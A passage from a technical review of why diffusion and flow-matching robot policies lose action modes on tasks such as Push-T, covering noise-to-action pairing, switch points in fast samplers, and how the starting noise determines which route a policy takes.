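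The task score gave no warning of any of this: the policies covered 95.2% of the target on average.

Collapse was less complete on some other tasks. In Place Shoe, which combines a choice of arm with a choice of direction, the four modes accounted for 37.8%, 37.8%, 24.4% and 0% of rollouts. These figures are averages over three seeds, so a single policy may be more lopsided.

To test whether the sampler was losing the modes, Zhang and colleagues replaced the network with the exact denoiser, which averages over recorded chunks. With the same sampler, it produced both directions in roughly equal numbers. They also gave both denoisers the same 256 starting noises and matched each output to its nearest expert chunk. The exact denoiser's outputs matched 174 different expert chunks, while each trained network's outputs matched 2.6 on average. For three of the ten networks, all the outputs matched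 a single expert chunk. The networks had lost most of the variety within the surviving direction too, since losing only the other direction should have left roughly half of the 174. The starting noise therefore had little effect on the action.

Zhang and colleagues do not name the sampler, but they state that the policies they compare use the same one, with the same number of denoising steps. If it was DDPM, the fresh noise added at each step did not restore the variety. Whether it was DDPM or DDIM, eight of these policies show no measurable choice of direction that could be located during denoising.

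### A denoiser that responds too weakly

Zhang and colleagues looked for the failure at the noise level where the two directions begin to separate. They moved a noisy chunk along the line that joins the averages of the two modes and measured how far the predicted clean action moved. This distance, the modality-response range, was 4.29 for the exact denoiser and 0.24 for the trained networks, which is 5.6% of the exact denoiser's range.

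In the worked example, the exact prediction along that line is D·tanh(√ᾱ·D·z/(1−ᾱ)), so its range cannot exceed 2D. If the same units apply, a range of 4.29 requires D to be at least 2.1. The example's value of D = 2 therefore seems to be the right order of magnitude for Push-T, although this estimate ignores the width of real modes.

A weak response is harmful if it lasts too long. Suppose a network always predicts an action slightly to the right of the midpoint, at b = 0.5, and starts to behave like the exact denoiser only at some signal share ᾱ. Under DDIM, a chunk that started at z₀ has by then reached

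z = √ᾱ · b + √(1−ᾱ) · z₀,

and it will finish on whichever side it now lies. The share of chunks that go right is Φ( b·√ᾱ / √(1−ᾱ) ). This is 60% if the network recovers at a signal share of 0.20, but 93% if it recovers at 0.90. A small bias is enough to remove most of a mode when the separation comes late. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar mechanism, in which small asymmetries from the randomness of training tilt the prediction and the sampler carries the tilt forward.

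They attribute the weak response to pairing each action chunk with an independent noise array during training. The network then has to learn, from limited data, how quickly its prediction should move from the average of the modes toward one of them as the noise falls. In robotics the modes lie close together, so they overlap over a wide range of noise levels.

*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) analyzes the problem mathematically and identifies the Lipschitz constant of the map from noise to actions as the quantity to control. This constant is the most that the action can change per unit change in the noise. Because the starting noise forms one connected region, a map that sends part of it left and the rest right must change steeply somewhere in between. A network that is too smooth there will produce action chunks between the modes or miss one of the modes.

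Sparse data is another possible explanation. An ordinary dataset pairs each recorded observation with the single chunk that followed it, even if the demonstrator could have acted differently. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, using a synthetic task with four equally common modes. Each version of their dataset had 1,000 observation–action pairs, made up of either 1,000 observations with one action each, 100 with ten, or 10 with a hundred.

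At the observations used in training, the policy trained on one action per observation produced actions from only one mode, apart from some draws outside every valid mode. The policy trained on a hundred actions per observation used all four modes evenly. Both had largely memorised their data, and a policy that memorises can only be as varied as the actions recorded at each observation. One random draw from four equally likely modes covers a quarter of the demonstrator's probability, while ten draws cover about 94% on average (1 − 0.75¹⁰). With 100,000 training pairs, the policy trained on one action per observation also recovered the modes, by generalising between neighbouring observations.

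These results suggest that independent pairing alone is not enough to cause collapse, since Chew Chia and colleagues used the standard denoising objective and still obtained all four modes. Sparse data does not obviously explain the Push-T result either. The exact denoiser there had at least 174 expert chunks available for one observation, and a network that memorised them all should have kept both directions. Perhaps the pusher's position differed slightly between demonstrations, and the network learned a separate action for each position. The training seed would then shift the boundary between these actions, and so determine which side the test state fell on. Rerunning the 256 starting noises with the pusher moved by a few pixels would help decide between these explanations.

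### Pairing noise with actions

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose changes only the pairing. In each training batch, the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for optimal matching, assigns the noise arrays to the chunks so that the total distance is as small as possible:

π* = argmin_π Σᵢ ‖ãᵢ − ε_π(i)‖.

Here ãᵢ is chunk i after rescaling, and π(i) is the index of the noise array it receives. Chunks that go left tend to receive noise that lies to the left, even though no one labels the modes. *Immiscible Diffusion* (2024) introduced the technique to speed up the training of image generators.

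With this assignment the response range on Push-T rose from 0.24 to 1.93, about 45% of the exact value. The rarest mode became more common on all seven tasks that Zhang and colleagues tried:

| Task | Rarest mode, standard training | Rarest mode, noise assignment | Task score, standard training | Task score, noise assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2.4% | 35.0% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Stack Blocks | 3.3% | 20.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
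| Place Bread | 4.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Place Shoe (four modes) | 0% | 16.0% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Rotate QR Code (four modes) | 0% | 11.1% | 86.7% | 73.3% |
| Fruit-to-Plate (real humanoid) | 0% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Can-to-Bin (real humanoid) | 0% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

The score is target coverage for Push-T and success rate for the other tasks. Success fell on five of the seven tasks, though the two drops on the humanoid were three and two rollouts out of 20, with a single trained policy per task. In Rotate QR Code, the previously missing mode came back, but only 40% of the attempts that used it succeeded.

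The timing of the assignment also matters. On Push-T, Zhang and colleagues switched it on at epoch 50. Using it from the start gave a similar balance but lowered coverage to 90.3%, and waiting until epoch 100 left 77.3% of rollouts in the dominant mode. Their rule is to switch it on once the task score reaches 60%, provided every mode still appears.

The data and batches were identical, so the comparison shows that pairing affects whether modes survive. It does not prove that independent pairing caused the original collapse, because noise that carries information about the mode might counteract a collapse that had another cause.

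For the same reason, a policy trained this way is a poor substitute for a standard one when studying commitment. Under independent pairing, a chunk that is nearly pure noise contains almost no information about its mode, but with the assignment, even pure noise is correlated with the mode during training, so the network can learn to predict a side from step 1. The policy may then commit earlier, and the predictions above for independent noise no longer apply.

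### High scores without a choice

Policies with one mode can score well on the usual benchmarks. According to *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025), multimodality does not explain why generative policies do well on them. The paper compared flow-matching policies with regression networks of the same architecture on 28 benchmarks. The flow policies were ahead by more than 5% on only a handful, mostly tasks that demand precision. Push-T did not show a substantial gap.

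They then looked for modes directly, by sampling many actions from each of several observations chosen for their ambiguity. In Push-T, at the block's symmetry axis, where left and right are equivalent, all the sampled trajectories went to one side. The samples also formed a single cluster in Kitchen, where the robot can begin with any of several subtasks, and in Tool-Hang, an insertion task.

In another test, Pan and colleagues replaced each sampled action with the average of the actions generated from 64 starting noises. If the samples were split between passing left and right of an obstacle, the average would lead straight into it. The score fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T, from 0.99 to 0.97 on Kitchen and from 0.80 to 0.76 on Tool-Hang. Some states could still have two modes despite these small losses, because most moments in an episode involve no choice and the robot can recover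 from a bad average when it next replans.

Pan and colleagues also removed the variety from the data by recording new demonstrations with a flow policy that always started from zero noise, so each observation led to one action. Flow's success rate was 0.78 against regression's 0.58 on the human demonstrations, and 0.72 against 0.64 on the new ones. Multimodality cannot account for the 8-point gap on the new data, but the gap was 20 points on the human data. Pan and colleagues accept that some hidden multimodality may remain in the human data.

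In their Kitchen experiments, regression networks completed the subtasks in about as many different orders over 1,000 episodes as flow policies did. A regression network has no starting noise, so its variety must come from differences in what it observes. Different behaviour in different episodes is therefore poor evidence that a policy chooses between modes while denoising.

Pan and colleagues explain the missing modes much as Chew Chia and colleagues do. They argue that recorded observations have many dimensions and seldom lie close together, so a policy can fit the data by switching sharply from one action to another as the observation changes. Their experiments used flow policies with nine deterministic steps and did not test stochastic sampling.

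The argument concerns standard benchmarks, so policies may still learn two modes on tasks built to have them. In a small example with two actions recorded at the same state, Pan and colleagues found that a flow policy learns both, while regression predicts an action between them. In *MARS Policy*, Jia, An and colleagues (2026) trained a flow policy on 200 demonstrations of a navigation task with four passages. In 100 rollouts, the policy used the passages 20, 24, 29 and 24 times.

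This variety can still disappear with less data or longer training. On a real robot, Jia, An and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations of grasping a mug by the rim and 100 by the handle, from the same initial states. When they cut the data to 50 demonstrations or extended training to 800 epochs, the flow policy drifted towards one grasp. Zhang and colleagues also found that standard policies concentrated on fewer modes as training went on, so a finding that a policy has two modes applies only to the checkpoint tested.

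### Choices at a few moments

Even a task with several valid routes offers a choice only now and then. In the navigation task, the robot has a choice at the junction but not inside a narrow gate. MARS, the policy that Jia, An and colleagues built around this observation, adds noise mainly where the demonstrations vary. To measure the variation around a recorded moment i, they find the m = 20 moments with the most similar recent actions and compare what came next:

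Sᵢ = (1/m) · Σⱼ |aᵢ − aⱼ|,

where a is the next action chunk and the formula applies to each action dimension separately.

S is useful for finding candidate moments, but a high value does not establish that there are two modes. The average difference is 1 if half the neighbours went to −1 and half to +1, but it is also 1 if their actions are spread evenly between −1.5 and +1.5, with no separate modes. The neighbours also share only their recent actions, so they may have continued differently because the block was in a different place, which the policy can observe.

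MARS uses S during training to set a weight w between 0 and 1 for each action dimension. Denoising then starts from

a₀ = (1−w) · (recent actions) + w · (Gaussian noise).

Where w is small, the robot's recent motion largely determines the starting point, and the policy may need only one step instead of the maximum of ten.

Pooling all the chunks of an episode would hide the few that offer a choice between modes. If only the first of the 38 chunks in a Push-T episode offers a choice, the other 37 (97%) have a mode probability near 0 or 1 from the start, so the pooled chunks meet the 95% criterion before any denoising. A commitment step is meaningful only for chunks generated at a fork.

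### One chunk and a whole rollout

A policy commits within a chunk when all sixteen actions follow the same route. Persistence across the rollout means that the next chunk, although it starts from new noise, continues on the side that the last one took.

The 40-step rollouts of Chi and colleagues involve both. At eight executed actions per chunk, each rollout contains five chunks. If every chunk picked a side independently with equal odds, only one rollout in 16 would stay on one side throughout. The steady rollouts in the figure therefore suggest that, once the pusher had moved, the policy favoured the side the pusher was already on because of the new observation. That preference has to be strong, because if each of the four later chunks stayed on the same side with probability 0.9, only 66% of rollouts would have no reversals, compared with 96% at a probability of 0.99.

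Feedback can also exaggerate a bias. If the pusher hovers near the midpoint until one side has had two more chunks than the other, and each chunk goes right with probability 0.6, the rollout ends on the right 69% of the time. Rollout counts alone can therefore make a policy look more collapsed than its individual chunks are. Feedback can't be the whole explanation in the Push-T study by Zhang and colleagues, because the variety was already missing from single chunks in the test with 256 starting noises.

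### Checking a fixed observation

A researcher should therefore check whether single action chunks, sampled at one fixed observation, fall into two modes before looking for a commitment step. The observation should come from a fork, before the robot has started along either route. The researcher can use the exact denoiser's weights at pure noise to confirm that nearby demonstrations follow both routes.

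The next step, which doesn't require running the robot, is to hold the network's input fixed and generate a few hundred complete chunks from different starting noises, using the sampler under study. Each chunk is labeled left, right or neither. The "neither" label is needed because a policy can also produce invalid actions between the modes. If 50 out of 50 chunks go right, the true share of left could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. With 256 out of 256, the limit is about 1%.

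Chew Chia and colleagues summarise such samples with entropy and mode recall@N, the share of the demonstrator's probability in modes that at least one of N samples reaches. When N is large, recall can overstate how well a policy covers the modes. A policy that splits 97.6% to 2.4% between two equally demonstrated modes has an expected recall@100 of about 96%, but an entropy of only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

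The rarer mode needs a share well above 5%, or the 95% criterion may already hold at pure noise. A minimum of 20% seems reasonable, since an 80–20 split barely changed the predicted commitment level in the worked example. The check should cover several training seeds and the exact checkpoint under study. Moving the pusher slightly and sampling again would also help. If nearly all the chunks switch from one side to the other, the policy has a sharp boundary between the two observations and no choice at either.

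The *Push-T Controlled Bimodal Teleop Dataset* is a possible starting point. It has two equally good routes around the block, with 50 demonstrations on each side. But the pusher's starting position varies by up to 15 pixels, so a network could learn to choose the side based on that position. Chew Chia and colleagues recommend asking the demonstrator for several actions from the same state when it is possible to return to it. They tried this in a simulated truck-unloading task with four possible grasps. At one state from a problem outside the training set, ten samples from the resulting policy reached three of the grasps, while all ten from a conventionally trained policy approached the same one.

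## Watching modes separate and cutting the process short

If a policy produces both routes from one observation, a researcher can watch its noisy chunks split into two groups, or stop the usual denoising early and count the routes that remain. Zhao and colleagues did both in *Hybrid Consistency Policy* (October 2025; *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*, 2026). Their results are the most direct published evidence on Push-T and Avoiding, but their goal was a faster policy, and they did not measure when individual chunks commit.

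### A stochastic prefix and one jump

Zhao and colleagues start with a teacher, an ordinary diffusion policy that takes 80 DDPM steps per chunk. They use it to train a student network to jump from a partly denoised chunk to a finished one in a single pass. When the robot runs, the first denoising steps are stochastic, and the jump replaces the rest. With 25 stochastic steps before the jump, generating a chunk on the real robot took 0.17 seconds, compared with 0.54 for the teacher.

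The student has two training objectives. One keeps its predictions consistent along each deterministic denoising path, so that neighbouring points lead to the same finished chunk. The other, a denoising objective, makes individual predictions more accurate.

Like DDIM in the worked example, an ideal jump sends each chunk to the mode on its current side of the midpoint. This fixes the mode of every chunk, including those that further DDPM steps could still have moved across the midpoint. A varied set of finished actions therefore does not prove that the chunks had committed before the switch.

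### The rule for switching

Zhao and colleagues choose the switch step by looking at how the noisy chunks are distributed. At each step they fit Gaussian mixtures to a set of samples and let the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) choose the number of modes. For a mixture with p parameters, fitted to n samples with likelihood L,

BIC = p · ln n − 2 · ln L,

and the mixture with the lowest value wins. An extra mode has to improve the fit enough to pay for its parameters. The rule also takes account of the gap between the modes, the remaining noise and the rate at which the density is changing.

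Zhao and colleagues use these measurements to divide the stochastic process into three phases. Before the bifurcation, noise dominates and there are no clear branches. In the second phase, the branches are stable, the samples contract fastest, and the noise has decayed. In the last phase, the samples contract further within their branches. They place the feasible window for switching at about steps 15 to 25 of 80, where contraction is fast and noise is low.

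The number of modes that BIC finds depends partly on the number of samples, n. The improvement in fit grows in proportion to n, but the penalty grows only with ln n. With enough samples, BIC can detect two heavily overlapping groups before the density has two peaks, while with few samples it can miss them until later. Anyone repeating the measurement should therefore use the same number of samples or report how the number of modes changes with n.

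Zhao and colleagues describe the prefix as the high-noise part of denoising, yet their rule requires the noise to have fallen. Both can be true if the description refers to the noise in the chunk and the rule refers to the fresh noise the sampler has yet to add. On the squared cosine schedule, a chunk at step 25 of 80 is still 78% noise by variance, but the sampler has already added roughly 80% of the fresh noise it will add during denoising.

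### Five steps against twenty-five

The main test compares a 5-step prefix with a 25-step prefix. In simulation, Zhao and colleagues ran 100 trials per task and measured variety as entropy in bits. On Push-T, entropy was 0.47 with the short prefix, 0.92 with the long one and 0.99 for the teacher. For two modes, these values correspond to splits of about 90–10, 66–34 and 56–44. At this sample size, the difference between the long prefix and the teacher could be chance, but the drop with the short prefix is too large to be chance. Success rates were 59% with the short prefix, 64% with the long one and 69% for the teacher.

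The contrast was sharper on Avoiding, where the long prefix gave 2.08 bits of entropy over five solution families, similar to the teacher, and the short prefix gave zero because the policy kept to one route that worked. Success rates were similar, at 87% for the long prefix, 86% for the short prefix and 89% for the teacher. In simulation, a 50-step DDIM version of the policy had lower success and less variety than the long-prefix version.

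The real-robot results, from 20 trials per task, were less regular. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by entropy in bits.

| Real task | DDPM, 80 steps | DDIM, 50 steps | 25-step prefix | 5-step prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 70%, 0.94 | 70%, 0.75 | 55%, 0.94 | 5%, 0 |
| Avoiding | 90%, 1.69 | 100%, 0 | 90%, 1.73 | 70%, 1.28 |
| Pick and place | 75%, 0.84 | 60%, 0.41 | 75%, 0.84 | 40%, 0.81 |

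The apparent collapse on real Push-T resembles the one in simulation but is probably not evidence about modes, because the short prefix succeeded only once in 20 trials and a single success always has zero entropy. This assumes that Zhao and colleagues counted only successful trials, and several of their entropies fit only if they did. For example, DDIM succeeded in 12 of 20 trials on the pick-and-place task, and splitting those successes 11 to 1 gives its entropy of 0.41. No split of all 20 trials between two modes gives that value.

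In the other two tasks, the short prefix kept much of the variety. On pick and place, its entropy was 0.81, almost the same as with the long prefix, though it succeeded about half as often. On Avoiding, it produced three families, one fewer than the long prefix. So a five-step prefix clearly lost modes in simulation, but on the real robot it mainly made the actions less accurate.

### Why an early jump can lose modes

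Zhao and colleagues conclude that switching too early collapses the branches before they have stabilised. Their simulation results fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that the student is bad at jumping from very noisy chunks.

In theory, a deterministic jump can preserve every mode even from pure noise, so if the short prefix yields a single route, the likely cause is an error in the student.

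Such errors are easier to make early in denoising. At a signal share of 0.01, noised left-hand and right-hand demonstrations overlap almost completely, so the student has to map very similar inputs to opposite sides of the post. Its denoising objective may make this harder, because if it applies to the jump itself, it rewards predicting the average action given the noisy chunk. With D = 2 and a signal share of 0.01, a chunk at z = 1 would then have a target of 0.39, close to the midpoint. At a signal share of 0.22, a typical right-hand chunk would have a target of 1.6, most of the way to the right-hand mode.

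The ablation therefore measures how early this particular student can finish a chunk without losing modes. A better student might manage it after five steps and a worse one only after forty, but the teacher's own chunks would still commit at the same step.

The evidence for the choice of switch step is also limited. Zhao and colleagues report success and entropy for only two prefix lengths, and show pictures of Avoiding rollouts for switches between steps 5 and 25. These results cannot locate a threshold in that range or show whether variety levels off after step 25. They also acknowledge that they tuned the switch rule's parameters by hand and have no full theory behind it. The window of steps 15 to 25 is best read as a setting that worked for an 80-step teacher.

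### Converting the window to signal share

Zhao and colleagues give the window in steps, so comparing it with other policies means assuming a noise schedule. On the squared cosine schedule that Chi and colleagues used, the signal share after step n of 80 is about sin²(πn/160). The table also gives the predictions for D = 2 if DDPM sampling continued from each step.

| Step of 80 | Signal share ᾱ | Side matches final mode | Chunks at least 95% certain |
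|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 58% | under 1% |
| 15 | 0.08 | 73% | 4% |
| 25 | 0.22 | 86% | 39% |
| 43 | 0.56 | 99% | 95% |

At step 25, just past the two-peak threshold of 0.20, the histogram of noisy chunks would have two modes. But if the sampler kept adding noise, about one chunk in seven would still finish on the opposite side.

A different schedule would change the conversion drastically. On the linear schedule common in early image models, rescaled to 80 steps, the signal share at step 25 is about 0.008. The density could then have two peaks only if

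D > √((1−ᾱ)/ᾱ) ≈ 11.

That is implausible for these eight-action chunks. If each action has two coordinates scaled between −1 and 1, D cannot exceed √16 = 4. Zhao and colleagues saw stable branches by step 25, so their schedule was probably closer to the squared cosine.

We can also use the window to estimate when chunks would commit. If the density first has two peaks between steps 15 and 25 on the squared cosine schedule, D is between about 3.3 and 1.9. This is consistent with the response Zhang and colleagues measured on Push-T, which implies that D is at least 2.1. For equal modes with D in this range, it would take until somewhere between steps 31 and 45, at signal shares of 0.32 to 0.60, for 95% of DDPM chunks to be at least 95% likely to end in one particular mode.

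Step 25 would be the commitment step only if D were about 4.3, which is more than is possible for a chunk of 16 such numbers. The estimate assumes narrow, equally common modes and a nearly exact score, so the step numbers are rough. The order of events is more reliable, and a researcher who analysed the teacher at step 25 would probably find many chunks that could still end up in either mode.

### Conflicting mode counts on Push-T

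The teacher split about 56–44 on simulated Push-T, while Zhang and colleagues' policies collapsed almost completely, with 97.6% of rollouts going in each policy's preferred direction. Both groups trained diffusion policies on a task with the same name, and sampling error cannot explain the difference.

A lucky training seed alone is also unlikely to explain it. The mean and standard error that Zhang and colleagues report imply that, in the most mixed of their ten policies, 8 of 50 rollouts (16%) went the less common way. That is far below the figure of about 44% for Zhao and colleagues' teacher.

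The choice of sampler is a more promising explanation. In the Push-T studies, even splits have come from DDPM, and strongly one-sided results mostly from deterministic sampling. One of these studies, *Consistency Policy* (Prasad, Lin and colleagues, 2024), trained a faster policy from a deterministic teacher.

| Study | Sampler | Modes on Push-T |
|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | DDPM, 100 steps | Both sides, described as equally likely |
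| Zhao and colleagues, simulation | DDPM, 80 steps | About 56–44 |
| Zhao and colleagues, real robot | DDPM, 80 steps | About 9–5 among 14 successes |
| Zhao and colleagues, real robot | DDIM, 50 steps | About 11–3 among 14 successes |
| Prasad and colleagues | Deterministic teacher | Favours one side |
| Pan and colleagues | Flow matching, 9 steps | One side only |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not named | 97.6% in one direction |

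The results would fit a simple pattern if Zhang and colleagues used a deterministic sampler. But DDPM and DDIM differ by only two trials on the real robot, and no study in the table compares the samplers on a single checkpoint with enough rollouts at a fixed observation. That comparison would take little effort, since it needs no new training.

Training length may also matter. Zhang and colleagues' standard policies lost modes gradually. Both directions still appeared when coverage of the target first passed 60%, but one had mostly vanished by the time coverage reached 95.2%. Zhao and colleagues' teacher succeeded in 69% of trials. Success and coverage are different measures, but the teacher may have been early enough in training to still have both modes. Counting modes at several checkpoints of one training run would test this.

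The two studies may also differ in their starting states, since Zhang and colleagues tested only one. If Zhao and colleagues varied the starting position across their 100 trials, an even split could come from a policy that always goes left from some positions and always right from others. Chew Chia and colleagues observed related behaviour in their synthetic task, where a policy trained on one action per observation also produced essentially one action at new observations, however far these were from the training data.

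At least part of the variety in the simulated Push-T results depends on how the chunk is denoised, so varied starts cannot explain all of it. When the prefix was shortened, the share of the rarer mode fell from about 34% to 10%. If the observation alone decided the side, the split should have stayed roughly the same.

The labels may also differ because Zhang and colleagues included failed rollouts, whereas Zhao and colleagues apparently left them out on the real robot. If one mode fails more often than the other, counting only successes can make a split look more or less even than it is. Suppose a policy goes left in 70% of its trials and right in 30%, but succeeds in only half of the left trials and in all of the right ones. Its successes then split 54–46 between left and right. This could account for a moderate discrepancy, but it could not make a policy that always turns the block the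 same way appear to use both directions.

The training data also differed, but Zhang and colleagues used mirrored demonstrations, which should have helped preserve both modes. That makes the collapse harder to explain.

None of these differences is a conclusive explanation, but the sampler and the length of training seem the most promising because each has some support from other results on the same task.

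### Samplers with one, two or three steps

Other fast samplers also remove most of the denoising steps, but their effect on modes is less clear. *Consistency Policy* trains a student model to cover a deterministic path in one pass. The student can also use three passes, producing a finished chunk in the first, then twice adding back some noise and denoising again, with less noise the second time.

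Prasad and colleagues report that their student lost some of Diffusion Policy's variety and favoured one side of Push-T, but they give no counts. The loss was barely visible in the task scores. The student covered 82% of the target with one pass and 84% with three, compared with 87% for DDPM and 78% for DDIM.

The student may have inherited its bias from the deterministic teacher, which also favoured one side despite taking many steps. Prasad and colleagues suspect that Diffusion Policy gets its variety from stochastic sampling, though for an ideal network the starting noise alone would be enough.

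Shrinking the student's starting noise could also make a negligible bias look like a collapse, even if the network has learned both modes. Prasad and colleagues found that success on a different task improved when they shrank this noise by a factor of T, the maximum noise level in training. If T is 80, a common setting for this type of model, nearly all starts lie very close to the midpoint. An ideal student would still divide them evenly between left and right, but if the boundary is off by 1/80 of the usual standard deviation, 84% of the starts fall on one side. At twice that error, about 98% do.

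*Toward Real-Time VLAs* (Wu, Shen et al., 2026) speeds up π0.5, a flow-based vision-language-action model (VLA) that generates robot actions from camera images and a written instruction. It reduces the model's ten network passes to two. The first covers 70% of the flow interval and generates a coarse action chunk, and the second covers the remaining 30% and refines it. The time to generate a chunk fell from 61.6 to 22.0 milliseconds.

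They chose this division after recording the velocity at each of the ten original steps for six observations. The velocity's size and direction were broadly stable through the early and middle steps, and its direction changed most at the end. This could mean that the policy picks its mode at the start and works out the details in the later steps.

The measurement is not sensitive enough to support that reading. A chunk in this policy has 700 numbers (50 actions with 14 each), so its noise has a typical length of √700 ≈ 26. A choice that moves the chunk by D = 2 turns the velocity by only about 4°, which could easily go unnoticed in a plot of the whole velocity. Wu and colleagues also kept the starting noise fixed, so they could not tell from the recordings whether other starts would lead to other modes.

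For an ideal network, the long first step does not select a mode at all. At pure noise, the noisy chunk contains no information about which demonstration it came from, so the best velocity prediction points towards μ, the average of the demonstrated actions. A step that covers 70% of the interval gives

x = ε + 0.7 · (μ − ε) = 0.7 · μ + 0.3 · ε.

With the midpoint at zero and D = 2, every chunk now lies at 0.3·ε, close to the midpoint. Properly noised demonstrations at this flow time would be centred at −1.4 and +1.4. If the second pass then uses the ideal velocity at that point, it produces the action

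â = 2 · tanh(4.67 · ε).

A sample that starts at ε = 0.5 ends at 1.96, almost exactly on the right-hand mode. Both modes remain, and the second pass separates them, although the sign of the starting noise had already determined which mode the sample reaches. Wu and colleagues train their policy's second pass on a slightly different target, but the argument about the first pass still applies.

Their robot experiments on folding T-shirts do not test this prediction, because a policy could lose all but one way of folding a shirt and still succeed just as often. With one method of joining successive chunks, successes fell from 29 of 30 trials for a five-pass baseline to 26, and with another they fell from 23 for a ten-pass baseline to 21.

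With a single step, the same calculation gives x = μ, so the starting noise has no influence. *When One Step Is Enough* (Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues, 2026) compared one step with the usual four to ten in six VLAs and a smaller baseline. One step matched the full sampler's success rate to within three percentage points in 23 of 36 simulated comparisons, but it produced less diverse trajectories, which is consistent with the noise losing its influence. If the demonstrations had often included equally good routes around an obstacle, averaging them should have caused far more failures. The high success rates therefore suggest that most observations in these benchmarks give the policy few distinct actions to choose from, as Pan and colleagues also found when they averaged sampled actions.

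## What the starting noise decides

In policies that use DDIM or flow matching, the observation and the starting noise already fix the finished action chunk, so the choice arguably happens before step 1 rather than during denoising.

In the symmetric two-mode example with an ideal network, the sign of z at the start determines the side. In a trained network, the boundary between starting values that lead to different sides may be curved, blurred or missing, so this result needs testing on real policies.

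### Regions of starting noise

The most direct statement of this view dates from October 2026. Ma, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, analyse what a flow-matching policy does with its starting noise at one fixed observation. Let F be the map from a starting noise array ε to a finished chunk. The noise zone of mode k is the set of starts that lead to it,

Z_k = { ε : F(ε) belongs to mode k }.

Their first theorem assumes that F is continuous and reproduces the distribution of actions exactly. The zones then do not overlap, they cover all the noise except a boundary of zero probability, and

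P(ε in Z_k) = P(action in mode k).

If 30% of the actions at an observation go left, 30% of the starting noise leads left. This follows because each start leads to one chunk, so no start can belong to two modes, and the policy finishes in mode k exactly when its start is drawn from zone Z_k. The theorem doesn't determine the shape of the zones, and it applies to one observation at a time, so the zones may move when the block moves a little.

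The second theorem concerns shape. It assumes that F stretches or shrinks distances by at most a factor e^Λ, where Λ adds up the steepness of the velocity field over the whole flow. Let γ be the distance from a finished chunk to the nearest boundary between modes. Every start within

R = e^(−Λ) · γ

of the original one then leads to the same mode, and two starts that lead to different modes are at least R + R′ apart. A mode that forms one connected region of actions also has a connected noise zone, so the zones of an ideal flow are not scattered fragments.

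The guaranteed radius R is nearly useless when the modes are far apart. F must then be extremely steep at the boundary, where neighbouring starts go to opposite sides, and Λ depends on the steepest point. For two modes with D = 2 and a residual noise of 0.1 on the finished action, the upper bound that Ma and colleagues derive for Λ is about 2,009, which makes R equal to e^(−2009) times γ. Most starts are much farther than that from the boundary. In the worked example, two-thirds of them are at least 0.43 away.

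A trained network only approximates F. Ma and colleagues show that this approximation can change the mode only where the error in the finished chunk is at least γ, the distance to a boundary. The error is larger when demonstrations are few, especially of a rare mode, when the network cannot change its output steeply enough, and when the sampler takes few steps. If a network's output can change at most ten times as fast as its starting noise and D = 2, the 8% of starts within 0.1 of the dividing line finish within 1 of the midpoint, between the two routes. With an exact flow and a standard deviation of 0.3 within each mode, only 0.04% would finish there.

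Neither theorem applies to a policy that has lost a mode. In the collapsed Push-T policies of Zhang and colleagues, nearly all starting noise samples must have led to the same direction.

### Four routes through a wall

Ma and colleagues looked for these zones in a standard flow policy they had trained without mode labels, on a navigation task with four routes to the goal. They ran it 1,000 times and recorded the starting noise of the first chunk, keeping only the eight numbers for vertical movement. They labelled the 939 successful runs by the height at which the robot crossed the wall.

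The average starting noise increased from the lowest route to the highest (−0.303, −0.182, 0.135 and 0.286), but the starting values for neighbouring routes overlapped heavily.

Ma and colleagues do not report how accurately the noise predicts the route, but the averages allow a rough estimate. If each average is taken over all eight numbers, and the noise within each route is roughly bell-shaped, the mean of a run's eight numbers would identify its route about 46% of the time, compared with 28% for always guessing the most common route. The mean would distinguish the upper two routes from the lower two in about 79% of runs.

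They also tested whether the noise could influence the route. They centred the Gaussian source on each route's average noise, left its standard deviation at 1, and ran the policy 100 times per source:

| Source of the starting noise | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Route 4 | Failed or stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian (1,000 runs) | 19% | 24% | 27% | 24% | 6% |
| Centred on the mean for route 1 | 62% | 27% | 8% | 2% | 1% |
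| Centred on the mean for route 2 | 52% | 29% | 9% | 6% | 4% |
| Centred on the mean for route 3 | 6% | 15% | 34% | 43% | 2% |
| Centred on the mean for route 4 | 3% | 8% | 29% | 56% | 4% |

Moving the source mean clearly changes which route the policy takes, but it selects only the outer routes with any reliability. When the mean was set for route 2, the policy took route 1 more often than route 2.

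The overlap does not show that the zones of a single chunk are blurred, because each run drew fresh noise at every replanning, and this later noise could also affect the route. The first chunk may even have ended before the robot had to choose a route. A cleaner test would hold the observation fixed near the wall and label the finished chunk rather than the whole run.

The resampling results may also include the effect of later chunks. Under the rough estimate's assumptions, shifting only the first chunk's noise to the mean for route 1 should raise that route's share to about 36%. The observed share was 62%, which would make sense if Ma and colleagues shifted the noise at every replanning. An uneven shift across the eight numbers could also have strengthened the effect.

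Their own method makes the zones explicit during training. Someone labels the modes in the demonstrations, and each mode gets its own Gaussian source. The sources are far apart where the demonstrations diverge and merge where the demonstrations agree. The network doesn't receive the label, so the starting point is its only information about which mode to produce. On four simulated tasks with two modes each, the policy succeeded in the requested mode in 86% to 100% of runs. On three real-robot tasks it averaged 84%, compared with 41% for a policy that received the mode label as an extra input.

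These results show that a network can learn to use the starting noise to determine the mode. They provide little evidence about standard policies because, as with the noise assignment of Zhang and colleagues, the pairing makes even pure noise informative about the mode.

### Steering a frozen policy through its noise

Stronger evidence about standard policies comes from attempts to improve them without retraining. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) leaves the policy's weights unchanged and trains a second, smaller network, by trial and error from a reward, to choose the starting noise for each observation. The paper uses this method, diffusion steering via reinforcement learning (DSRL), with DDIM or flow sampling.

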